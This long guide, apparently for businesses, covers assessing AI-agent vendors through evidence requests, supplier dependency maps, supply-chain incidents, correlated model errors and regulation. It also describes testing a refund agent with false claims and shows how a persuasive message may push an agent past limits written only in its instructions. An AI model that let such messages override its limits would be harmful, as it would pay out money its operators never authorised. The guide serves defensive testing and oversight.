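Clients that can't learn much from questionnaire answers often look at who else bought the product. Economists call this an information cascade, where each person sensibly copies earlier decisions and so adds no new information. Abhijit Banerjee published one model of this in 1992, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published another the same year.

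Suppose half of all vendors like the refund vendor are sound, and each client's review is right 70% of the time. The clients decide one after another, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. The first client's review is favorable, so it accepts the vendor. The second client's review is also favorable, and it accepts too. There is now an 84% chance that the vendor is sound.

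The third client finds a problem. Its review is no better than either of the earlier two, so it cancels out one of them. The remaining review still makes the vendor 70% likely to be sound, so the third client accepts. The fourth client can work out that the third would have accepted whatever it found, so it learns nothing from that acceptance and is in the same position, as are the next 96 clients. After 100 acceptances, the chance that the vendor is sound is still 84%.

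Every client here has acted sensibly. If a review takes any money or effort, the third client shouldn't do one, because nothing it found could change its decision. Each of the first two reviews has a 30% chance of wrongly approving an unsound vendor, so all 100 clients would accept about 9% of unsound vendors in this way. If the clients had each done a review and published the findings, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

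Real vendors' websites list only the clients that accepted, so the list is weaker evidence than the model assumes. But some clients are much better at reviewing than others. A bank whose reviews are right 95% of the time would refuse the refund vendor after finding a problem, even if two ordinary clients had accepted it, so its acceptance is stronger evidence than the model assumes if it did its own review. A prospective client should ask a reference customer what it tested and what it found, since the customer's name alone doesn't show either.

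When the company behind the deepdelver post was considering Delve, sales staff mentioned Lovable, Bland and Wispr Flow within minutes of starting a demonstration. The company noticed warning signs but signed anyway, reasoning that a product good enough for Lovable must be sound. But Lovable's name was evidence only that it was a customer, not of what it had checked or how it used the product. A large retailer on the refund vendor's list might likewise use the agent only to look up orders.

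Bikhchandani and his co-authors pointed out that a small amount of new public information can reverse a cascade, because everyone in it knows how little evidence it rests on. If one client showed others a log of the agent paying a false claim, that log could outweigh 39 names on a website.

### Five questions rewritten as requests for evidence

A vendor can copy a policy from a template, but not a record of something that happened in its own systems on a particular day. The table rewrites five ordinary questions for the refund vendor so that each requires such a record. The client should remind the vendor to remove shoppers' names from these records.

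| Usual question | Request for evidence | Replies that should worry the client |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent have safeguards against false claims? | The log of the first refund the agent refused on 12 November, with the shopper's message and the order record it looked up | A fraud policy, or a log that doesn't show why the agent refused |
| Do you have a process for changing AI models? | The record of the last model change, with its date, both model versions, the test results and the name of the person who approved it | No record of the September change, or tests of speed and cost only |
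| Do you carry out penetration tests? | The tester's name, the dates, the page of the scope that mentions the refund agent, and one finding with proof of the repair | An automated scan, or a scope that covers only the website |
| Does a person review large refunds? | The number of refunds in November above the review limit, how many the reviewer stopped, and the record of one of those | Several hundred reviews and no refund stopped |
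| Do you have a plan for AI incidents? | The timeline of the last wrong refund, from payment to discovery to the message telling the client | "We have had no incidents", from an agent that handles thousands of claims |

A scan is a worrying reply to the third request because it looks so much like a real test. According to deepdelver, Delve told the company that a scan by an online tool could replace the penetration test it had paid for. A scan checks software for known weaknesses, but it would not test how the agent responds to a lie, such as a false claim about a kettle.

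The record of the model change is probably the most useful single document to request. A vendor that handled the September change properly can find it in minutes, and the client learns whether any test involved a shopper making a false claim. The date of the change also shows whether the SOC 2 period and the latest AIUC-1 retest cover the model now in use.

A dishonest vendor could have an AI tool write a convincing log in seconds. The client can make this harder by choosing the date itself and asking to see the record in the live system during a video call. An existing client can ask about a complaint from one of its own shoppers, since it already knows the details.

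These requests work best before the contract is signed, because a client that accepts a promise to send the logs later may never see them. In Cyentia's survey, 49% of vendor risk teams had the authority to block a new vendor over security concerns, but only 28% could end an existing contract. ProcessUnity reports that only 16% of organizations get at least 90% of the necessary fixes done before they start using a vendor, and that 18% get none done.

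Vendors can fairly object to the time this takes. If each of 100 clients sent all five requests and each set took three hours, the refund vendor would spend 300 hours on them, and it might refuse its smallest clients. A small client can ask for only the model change and the refused refund. The vendor will also be tempted to send everyone the same set of good examples, which would turn the evidence into another template. Clients can prevent this by each choosing their own week. If 100 clients choose at random, together they will cover about 86% of the weeks in a year.

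## Finding the suppliers that several vendors share

SOC 2 reports, certificates and questionnaires each describe one vendor, so a client can't learn from any one of them that two of its vendors depend on the same supplier. To find that out, the client has to compare the vendors' suppliers.

### Building a dependency map

A dependency map is a spreadsheet with a column for each vendor and a row for each kind of supplier. Seven rows are enough for most AI agents. They are the model provider, the cloud provider, the agent software that lets a model plan its steps and use tools, the gateway library that passes the agent's requests to a model provider, the login provider that checks who may sign in, the auditor, and the compliance platform. The gateway library often holds the keys for those requests. The auditor and the compliance platform run no part of the agent, but poor work by either can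 weaken several vendors' reports at once.

To fill in the map, a client can work in this order:

1. Start with the vendors whose agents can move money, read personal data or contact customers.
2. Copy what the vendors' documents already contain. The SOC 2 report should identify the auditor and the carved-out suppliers. Many vendors also publish a list of "subprocessors", the companies that handle personal data for them, because EU law requires them to get their clients' authorization before using one.
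3. Ask each vendor for the rest. Engineers can usually produce a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product and their versions.
4. Record the company behind each product name and how the vendor reaches it. Two vendors may use the same model, one directly and one through a cloud provider.
5. Mark every entry that appears more than once, including any supplier the client uses itself.
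6. Next to each marked entry, write down which document describes an outside examination of it, or "none".

Suppose a kitchenware retailer uses the refund agent, a second vendor's agent that pays invoices, and a third vendor's agent that chats with shoppers on its website. Each vendor has a clean SOC 2 Type II report. The retailer's map might look like this, with invented suppliers:

| Supplier | Refund agent | Invoice agent | Chat agent | Coverage in the three reports |
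|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | A | B | C | Carved out |
| Cloud provider | **X** | Y | **X** | Carved out |
| Agent software | Vendor's own | **F** | **F** | None |
| Gateway library | **G** | **G** | **G** | None |
| Login provider | **L** | M | **L** | Carved out |
| Auditor | P | Q | R | Named in each opinion |
| Compliance platform | **S** | **S** | T | None |

All three of the retailer's agents send every request through library G, which none of the auditors examined. The retailer's risk is therefore less spread out than it seems from its use of three model providers and three auditors. Nobody hid this dependency, but vendors tend to list the companies they pay, and G is free software that their engineers downloaded. An auditor could reasonably treat G as part of each vendor's own code and test only whether engineers approve changes to that code, without looking inside G.

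Sharing a library also lowers the retailer's chance of having any compromised agent. Suppose any gateway library has a 2% chance each year of a malicious release that reaches every vendor using it. With three different libraries, the retailer would have about a 6% chance of at least one compromised agent in a year, but only one chance in 125,000 of all three being compromised. With one shared library, both chances are 2%, and a malicious release would affect refunds, invoices and customer chat together. A retailer that could handle refunds by hand for a week might not manage all three jobs.

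A map of 40 vendors has 280 entries, and some vendors will refuse to fill in theirs or won't know the answers. The map also goes out of date whenever a vendor changes suppliers. A partial map is still useful, because a client needs only two matching answers to find a shared supplier. Three recent incidents show which entries matter and how much an audit could have helped.

### The stolen Drift tokens, August 2025

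Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their sales and support records. The connection used an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one program use another without asking for a password each time.

Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to MWE's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. From 8 August to at least 18 August, they used the tokens to copy data out of customers' Salesforce accounts. On 20 August Salesloft announced a security issue and asked customers to reconnect the two products, but according to Krebs on Security (2025), the notice did not mention the stolen tokens. Customers learned of the token theft on 26 August, when Google published a warning, 18 days after the intruders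 began copying data. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

The attackers then searched the copied data for passwords and keys to other systems, so a password that a customer had once pasted into a support ticket could lead to another break-in. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026), written for the security company Darktrace nearly a year after the thefts, also describes this search.

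Published accounts of the theft don't describe Salesloft's audit reports, so we can't tell from this case whether an attestation was wrong. A sound audit that included the development platform might have found weak logins there, or tokens stored where an intruder could read them. It probably would not have found the intruders, because auditors sample records rather than look for break-ins. A report covering a period that ended before March could also have been accurate.

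Salesforce's own attestations would not have helped either. Google said the thefts involved no vulnerability in Salesforce, so a customer could have read an accurate, clean report on Salesforce and still lost its data.

Customers did control how much of their Salesforce data the Drift token could read. No audit of Salesloft would examine that setting, which is a good reason to add an eighth row to the map, listing which of the client's own accounts each vendor can access and what it may do there. The retailer may find that its chat agent can read every customer record when it needs only names and email addresses.

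### The malicious LiteLLM releases, 24 March 2026

LiteLLM is a gateway library like the invented G. Developers download it from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. An attack on LiteLLM began further up the supply chain, with Trivy, a free tool that scans software for security weaknesses. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, explains that attackers obtained a token connected with LiteLLM by exploiting Trivy, then uploaded two releases containing malware to PyPI.

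FutureSearch (2026), the AI company that first reported the problem to PyPI, recorded that version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM appeared at 10:52 UTC. It contained a file that Python runs automatically whenever it starts, so the malware could run even in programs that did not use LiteLLM. The malware collected passwords, access keys and other secrets, sent them to the attackers, and tried to spread to the victim's other servers. By 12:30 FutureSearch knew that version 1.82.7 was also infected. At 13:03 it reported that the owner's account had closed the public discussion as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded it with messages. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the LiteLLM author's accounts. By 20:15 the infected versions were no longer available through normal installation.

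So for part of the day, users could not trust the place where they would normally look for a warning. When a client relies on its vendors to pass on bad news, a vendor may itself be waiting for news from a supplier that has lost control of its own accounts.

It is hard to tell how many companies installed the bad versions, because anyone can download a public package without registering. Mercor, whose former workers brought a class action over their data, is one known victim.

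LiteLLM had obtained certifications through Delve, but this does not show that flawed certifications led to the attack, because a company with an excellent auditor can also have a token stolen through a security tool it trusts.

An annual audit could not have caught two releases that were available for less than ten hours, but a sound one might have caught the weakness that made them possible. An auditor who asked which people and programs could publish a new version would have had a fair chance of noticing that a scanning tool could expose the means to do so. LiteLLM's repairs also addressed the publishing process. According to its *Security Update* (2026), the company released a clean version on 30 March through a new process with isolated environments, stronger checks and better separation of releases.

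A vendor that used LiteLLM would have avoided both bad releases if it had waited a week before installing new versions, although the same delay would leave it exposed for longer when a release fixes a known weakness. If the refund vendor and the invoice vendor both use library G but only one updates automatically, a bad release may hit only that one. A client that finds a shared library should therefore ask each vendor how soon it installs new versions.

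No one would have found Trivy by using the map. A client of the refund vendor might learn about the gateway library by asking one good question, but would probably not learn which scanner the library's developers used.

### From Context AI to Vercel, April 2026

Around February 2026, malware called Lumma Stealer, which copies passwords and login sessions, infected Context AI, a company that makes AI tools. According to Trend Micro, the attackers obtained Context AI's OAuth tokens for Google Workspace, Google's office software, and used them to get into the internal systems of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies. There they reached some customers' environment variables, the settings in which developers often keep passwords and keys.

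Vercel published a security bulletin on 19 April, and its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, named Context AI as the source of the attack. Vercel has not disclosed how many customers were affected, though Trend Micro describes the number as reportedly limited. On 24 April, Apostol reported in *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach* (2026) that Vercel had found further compromised accounts and a separate earlier incident that seemed unrelated.

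Context AI was also a Delve customer, and again there is no evidence that this caused the breach. A sound audit might have checked that staff computers ran protective software, but such software doesn't stop every infection.

An audit of Vercel could arguably have done more if the auditor had looked at which outside apps had access to the company's Google accounts. Auditors usually start from a list of suppliers, which companies often draw up from contracts and invoices, so an app that one employee connects to a work account in a few clicks may never appear on it. Google Workspace administrators can view the apps that staff have connected, so the refund vendor could answer a question about them in an afternoon.

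If the refund vendor hosted its website on Vercel, Context AI would have been three steps away from the vendor's clients. The clients could have found Vercel on a list of subprocessors, but would have had no reason to know of Context AI. Clients can ask a vendor which companies can reach its systems, but they have to rely on the vendor to ask its own suppliers the same question.

### Different models, similar mistakes

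The retailer's map shows three different model providers. The best evidence suggests that this variety gives less protection against one model's mistakes than it appears to. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models to see how often they made the same mistakes.

Two good models often agree because both are right, so the study looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, a public ranking of AI models from Stanford, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a ranking by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten possible answers. When two of those models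 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% at random.

Models from different companies agreed on wrong answers slightly less often than models from the same company, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. On Helm, accuracy mattered much more than company. By the study's estimates, when two models from different companies were both wrong, they would give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if both had average accuracy, and about 74% of the time if each was one standard deviation more accurate. Buyers tend to want the most accurate models, which also tend to make the most similar mistakes.

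Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. If one model does derive from the other, a client that listed them as separate suppliers would be mistaken and could not learn this from the vendors' documents.

These figures don't translate directly into a risk for the refund agent. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models, or people, would agree more often than random guessers. Each refund claim also has only one wrong answer, because the agent can only pay or refuse. The retailer cares whether two models go wrong on the same claim, and the 60% figure does not measure that.

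Another part of the study is closer to a refund decision, because it also involves judgments made from messy text. Twenty models rated how well applicants' resumes matched job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared the ratings with a person's. For two average models from different companies, the correlation between their departures from the person's ratings was about 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Some of that correlation comes from the method, because if the person's rating was off, every model would seem to err in the same direction.

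The study also found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company, because a judge accepts a wrong answer it would have given itself. Vendors sometimes add a second model to review an agent's decisions. If the refund vendor used provider B's model to check provider A's, the checker would catch some false claims but might accept the most convincing ones for the same reasons the agent did.

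Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues, using a different measure, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Wenger and Kenett found that on creative tasks, models' responses resembled one another much more than people's did. All three studies date from 2025, and none tested the models that vendors use now. If similarity still rises with accuracy, newer models would be more alike than the ones tested.

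Attacks on AI agents often transfer between models, so a false complaint that fools one firm's refund agent may well fool a rival's agent that runs on a different model.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

Financial regulators have the best figures on shared technology suppliers because banks must report their dependencies to them. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

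In the same survey, 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurance and contracts. Only 24% had deep knowledge of their suppliers' AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they built themselves. The respondents are regulated firms with risk departments, so the kitchenware retailer is unlikely to do better. Of these firms, 54% had difficulty applying their usual rules for managing model risk to models that vendors supply.

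Three providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in a survey covered by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Only about 100 firms completed the whole survey, and they reported their own data. In the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three accounted for 73% of reported cloud providers, but only 44% of model providers and 33% of data providers. The cloud figures may not be exactly comparable, but they suggest that concentration was high in both editions.

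In Cambridge Judge Business School's worldwide *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. At least 33% must therefore have used both OpenAI's and Google's. The three largest cloud providers served more than 80% of industry respondents.

These figures count customers or contracts, not how much harm a failure would do. A bank may use OpenAI only to summarize meetings. Using several providers also protects a firm only if it can switch between them. But a client can still use the figures to predict what its map will show. If three providers supplied every agent on the market, any client with four vendors would have at least two that rely on the same model provider. Concentration is probably similar outside finance, since insurance researchers at AIUC and elsewhere estimate that three model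 providers account for over 80% of deployments.

### How regulators treat critical suppliers

Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms keep registers of their contracts for technology services. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the EU's three financial supervisory authorities collected these registers and used them to find the suppliers on which the sector depends most. The retailer's spreadsheet does the same thing, but the regulators can see every firm's suppliers.

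In November 2025 the authorities named 19 critical providers. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), they include the largest cloud companies, data centers, network providers and suppliers of specialist financial technology. DORA's criteria are how much damage a provider's failure would do, how important its customers are, whether they depend on it for critical work, and how easily they could replace it. The 2025 list includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. DORA calls for a new list every year, so a firm should check the current one.

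DORA lets the authorities inspect these providers, request documents from them and make recommendations. This is much closer to an independent check than a SOC 2 report is, because the provider doesn't choose the examiner or the scope.

Under the United Kingdom's newer regime, the Treasury designates "critical third parties", and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA oversee the services these companies provide to financial firms. The first four were the UK or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, with oversight starting on 13 July 2026. The regulators oversee these companies because many firms rely on the same services, so one failure could hit several firms or markets at once, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). On 17 November the Treasury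 added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). The regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of this oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

The UK list contains no company whose main business is AI models, although Google and Microsoft sell access to models through their clouds. According to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026), Parliament's Treasury Committee had urged the government to designate AI providers as well as cloud providers. The Bank of England told the committee that a group of public and private organizations was working on concentration risks, including those from outside model providers.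 The Treasury can add companies at any time, though it expects the list to stay short.

Neither regime relieves a firm of its own checks. UK oversight covers only specific services from a supplier, and financial firms remain responsible for managing their suppliers. Firms outside finance, such as retailers, have no formal place in either system, though they may benefit if their cloud providers become more reliable as a result.

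The two lists also omit Salesloft, LiteLLM, Context AI and Vercel, the companies involved in the three incidents. Both regimes select suppliers whose failure could disrupt the whole financial system, and it would make little sense to treat a small software project like Amazon. But a small library can hold the keys to many agents, and attackers may find it easier to break into than a cloud provider. The retailer should therefore also examine the lesser-known suppliers on its map. Regulators are already watching the cloud provider in the second row, but library G in the fourth row may have had no outside examination.

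## Deciding what your own firm should check

After a client of the refund vendor has read the documents, asked its questions and mapped the shared suppliers, it still has to decide what to examine itself. Few firms have time to examine every vendor, and a check that repeats the auditor's work may add very little. A simple model helps show when another check is worth the effort.

### What a shared audit is worth

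All the inputs are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

- The refund agent has a serious flaw with a probability of 10%.
- If there is a flaw, the shared audit misses it 20% of the time.
- A client's own review misses it 60% of the time, because a client has fewer days and less access than the auditor.
- The vendor has 100 clients, and it fixes any flaw that the audit finds.

The audit in this model tests the agent itself, as AIUC-1 does. The vendor's SOC 2 report doesn't include such a test, so its miss rate for a flaw in the agent's decisions would be close to 100%.

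If all 100 clients rely on the audit, the chance that a flaw exists and the audit misses it is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. When that happens, all 100 clients are exposed, so the average number of exposed firms is 2. If each client instead reviews the agent alone and tells nobody what it finds, each has a 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% chance of being exposed, and the average rises to 6 firms.

This holds even if there is a fair chance that the audit is fake. If a real audit misses 20% of problems and a fake one misses all of them, half of all audits would have to be fake before the average miss rate reached 60%, the rate for a client's own review.

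The result changes if clients pass on what they find. Suppose the vendor fixes a flaw for everyone once any client finds it, so a flaw survives only if every reviewer misses it. Three client reviews then all miss a flaw 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), which is about as good as the audit, and four all miss it 13% of the time.

If five of the 100 clients also review the agent themselves after the audit, the chance of an undetected flaw falls from 2% to 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.6⁵, or about 0.16%, and the other 95 clients benefit without doing anything. But multiplying the miss rates is correct only if the reviews are independent, meaning that a flaw the auditor missed is no harder for the clients to find than any other flaw.

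### Flaws outside everyone's scope

The auditor and the five clients may all fail to test the same part of the agent. Suppose 10% of serious flaws lie outside the scope of every review. If every reviewer tests the agent with hidden instructions and none tests it with ordinary lies, one of those flaws could be the one that lets a shopper collect a refund for an order that never existed. The overall miss rates stay at 20% and 60%, so each reviewer's record looks the same as before.

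The new chance of an undetected flaw takes five steps to work out:

1. The chance that the agent has a flaw outside every scope is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. All the reviews miss it.
2. The chance that it has a flaw inside the scope is 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%.
3. The audit misses 20% of all flaws, and half of those are the 10% that it can't see. The rest come from the 90% inside its scope, so its miss rate there is 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 11.1%.
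4. In the same way, a client's miss rate inside the scope is 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 55.6%.
5. The chance that a flaw inside the scope gets past the audit and all five clients is 0.09 × 0.111 × 0.556⁵, or about 0.05%. Adding the 1% from the first step gives 1.05%.

| Client reviews added to the audit | Undetected flaw, if reviews are independent | Undetected flaw, if 10% of flaws are outside every scope |
|---|---|---|
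| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.56% |
| 2 | 0.72% | 1.31% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.003% |

The five reviews now remove less than half of the risk, and no number of further reviews with the same scope can bring it below 1%. A sixth review of that kind would lower it by about 0.02 percentage points. A review limited to the neglected area that found 40% of the flaws there would lower it by 0.4 points, about 17 times as much.

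A firm cannot know exactly what every other client leaves out, but it can compare the tests listed in the SOC 2 report, the categories in the AIUC-1 results and the headings of its own questionnaire, and look for losses it fears that appear in none of them.

### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers have dealt with this problem for decades under the name common-cause failure, in which one event or shared weakness disables several components meant to back each other up. The beta-factor model, a standard way to estimate it, assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures comes from causes that affect all the components at once.

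Suppose a plant has two pumps, each of which fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that affects both, such as contaminated fuel, both fail about once in 900 attempts. Adding a third pump with the same fuel supply reduces this only to about once in 1,000. Giving one pump a separate fuel tank would help more.

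*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that hardware components wear out independently, so duplicating them can make a system much more reliable, but that the same doesn't follow for software design mistakes. People also design audit scopes, so a gap in one is closer to a design mistake than to physical wear.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption for software. They studied N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program, a computer runs them all at once, and the system accepts the majority answer. The method relies on the versions rarely failing on the same input.

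Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

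Six versions never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. If they had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often, and in two cases eight versions failed together.

Several of the students made the same subtle mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases because the computer rounds the numbers. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming also shared several faults with the others. The students' shared background does not seem to explain the common faults, because every one that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities. They also did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped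 to correct.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The study does have limits. The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), most of the students had little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other problems. They concluded only that theory may overstate the benefit of extra versions, not that extra versions are useless. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that for the most reliable software no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently.

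Auditing an agent differs from writing a program, so we can't use the study to check whether 10% is the right figure for flaws outside every scope. It does support the general point that people working separately can make the same mistakes. It also suggests that the model overstates the chance of catching flaws inside the scope, because some of those are hard for everybody to find.

Suppose half of all flaws are obvious and half are subtle, and a client's review misses 30% of the obvious ones and 90% of the subtle ones. The average is still 60%. But five reviews together miss about 30% of flaws, nearly all of them subtle, compared with 8% if every flaw were equally hard to find.

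Running many AI reviews won't remove this problem. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun generating many versions of a program now that AI models make each one cheap to produce. A client could likewise have a model review the refund agent a hundred times in an afternoon, but most of the reviews would probably miss the same things.

Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers look for common failure modes and change the design to remove them, rather than counting on chance to make their components different. A relying firm can likewise design its own check to differ from the audit.

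### Why firms check too little

Five client reviews would help all 100 clients, but each client may prefer to leave them to others. Suppose a review costs $2,000 and an undetected flaw would cost each client $20,000. If reviews are independent, the first one lowers the chance of an undetected flaw from 2% to 1.2%. That reduction is worth $160 (0.8% of $20,000) to the client that pays for the review, and $16,000 to all the clients together.

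No sensible client would spend $2,000 on a first review to save itself $160, even though the group would gain eight times the cost. A fifth review is worth about $2,070 to the group, slightly more than it costs, while a sixth is worth only about $1,240. The 100 clients would therefore be best off with five reviews, but they will get none if each follows its own interest.

Economists call this the free-rider problem, because each client benefits from the others' reviews whether or not it does one. Mancur Olson observed in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group member with an unusually large stake may provide such a benefit for everyone. Here, a client that stood to lose more than $250,000 would pay for the first review even if nobody shared the cost, since 0.8% of $250,000 is $2,000. After that, a second client would need more than about $417,000 at stake to pay for another review.

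A small shop can benefit somewhat if the vendor also serves a large retailer, provided the retailer actually did a review.

A client that finds a flaw also has reasons to keep quiet. Some of the other clients may be its competitors, and its contract may forbid it to discuss the vendor's security. The vendor may also fix the flaw only in that client's account, for instance by adding a line to the agent's instructions, which leaves the other 99 clients exposed. The model's good result of 0.16% depends on the vendor fixing every finding for everyone. Firms can overcome some of these problems by paying for audits together and publishing what they find.

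However, a firm can't rely on other clients to check its own settings. If the retailer set the agent's refund limit at $2,000 when it meant $200, no other client's review will find the mistake, and the retailer gets the whole benefit of checking.

### Choosing which vendors to check

A retailer with ten days a year to check 40 vendors would probably do better to spend two days on each of the three agents that could hurt it most, and the other four days reading the remaining 37 vendors' documents, at a little under an hour each. Splitting the time evenly would allow two hours per vendor, which is enough to read a report but not to test an agent.

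To choose the three, the retailer can estimate how much money it could lose through each agent before anyone noticed. Suppose the refund agent handles 30 claims an hour at an average of $60. If something went wrong late on a Friday and the agent paid every claim, the retailer could lose up to $108,000 in the 60 hours before staff returned, minus the refunds that were due. The invoice agent might send $80,000 to a fraudster in a single bank transfer, which is hard to recover.

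The chat agent can't move money, and the easiest protection is to reduce its access to customer records. This takes minutes and protects against flaws that no review would find. For an agent that drafts product descriptions, which staff read before publishing, the firm only needs to look at the vendor's report.

A vendor can also move up the list if its attestation doesn't cover the agent's main task, as with the refund vendor's SOC 2 report, or if the retailer's dependency map shows that it shares a supplier with other vendors. A vendor can move down if its certificate names the right agent, tools and model, and its latest retest is recent.

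### What to test in your own deployment

The refund vendor's auditor never saw the settings the retailer chose, and the SOC 2 report makes the client responsible for them. The retailer should ask the vendor for a test copy of the agent, with invented orders and a payment account that moves no real money, and give that copy the same settings as the live agent.

**Permissions.** The most important thing to check is whether the payment system enforces the agent's limits or they appear only in its instructions. If the instructions tell the agent never to refund more than $200, a clever message may still get it to do so. A limit in the payment system holds regardless of the model's output. To test this, the retailer can use the agent's own account to request a $500 refund directly, without going through the model, and see whether the payment system refuses. It should also try three refunds of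 $150 on one order, a second refund for the same kettle, and a refund to a card that the shopper didn't pay with, because a limit on the size of a single payment stops none of these.

To test whether the agent refuses false claims, the retailer should write its own, preferably based on real disputes with its shoppers, and should not show them to the vendor beforehand. Fifty is a reasonable start. If the agent refuses all fifty, the retailer can be 95% confident that it would pay fewer than about 6% of similar claims. For a shop that gets 1,000 false claims a year at $60 each, paying 6% of them would cost $3,600, which may be tolerable. To get the figure below 1%, a shop would have to test about 300 claims and have the agent refuse them all.

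The retailer should send some claims several times, since an agent may answer the same message differently each time. If the agent pays a particular false claim one time in five, a single attempt has an 80% chance of missing the problem, and five attempts have a 33% chance. The test also needs some honest claims, because otherwise an agent that refuses every claim would get a perfect score. Even a good result covers only the kinds of lies the retailer thought of.

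The payment provider's records are the best check on the vendor's log because they don't come from the vendor. The retailer can pick ten refunds from those records, look for each one in the log, and then compare the monthly totals from the two sources. Each log entry should show the shopper's message, the order the agent looked up, the model version and the reason for the refund. A refund that is in the payment records but missing from the log is serious, because it means something can pay out money without the log recording it.

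**Shutdown.** On a quiet morning, the retailer should switch off the live agent and time how long the last refund takes to go through, because payments may still be waiting in a queue. It should do this once with the vendor's off switch and once by canceling the agent's access at the payment provider, which still works if attackers control the vendor's systems. Staff should then handle claims by hand for an hour or two to check that they still know how. The retailer also needs an alert, weekends included, that goes off when the day's refunds pass a set total, because a shutdown helps only after somebody notices the problem.

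These tests might take two days the first time and a few hours after that. The retailer should repeat them whenever the vendor changes the model, and replace some of the false claims each time in case the vendor has tuned the agent to refuse the old ones.

### How far financial firms may rely on attestations

Banks and other financial firms have less freedom to choose what to check. The strictest of the main rules is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024), which fills in details of DORA. When a technology supplier supports a firm's critical or important functions, the firm "shall not over time rely solely on certifications" or on audit reports the supplier provides.

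A firm may use a supplier's attestations only under eight conditions. It must be satisfied with the supplier's audit plan and with the auditor's competence. It must make sure that the scope covers the systems and key controls it has identified, and that future editions will cover them too. It must assess the attestations thoroughly and check that they are not obsolete. The audits must follow widely recognized standards and test whether the key controls worked. The firm also needs contractual rights to request changes to the scope and to carry out its own audits, alone or with other firms.

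A bank that used the refund agent for an important function could not rely on the vendor's SOC 2 report under these eight conditions. The report is Type II, so it includes tests of whether controls worked, but it leaves out the agent's decisions and covers a period before the vendor changed the model. A retailer outside finance could use the conditions as a checklist, although no one requires it to.

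The rule's phrase "over time" sets no deadline, and a firm could comply by commissioning a yearly audit against the same criteria as the supplier's report. In the model, that adds another review with the same scope, which cannot get the risk below 1%. The conditions about scope are more valuable because they can lead an auditor to look at something new. The European Commission's explanatory text also makes a firm's own audit, or one by an auditor it appoints, the normal method, with certificates and joint audits available "where appropriate".

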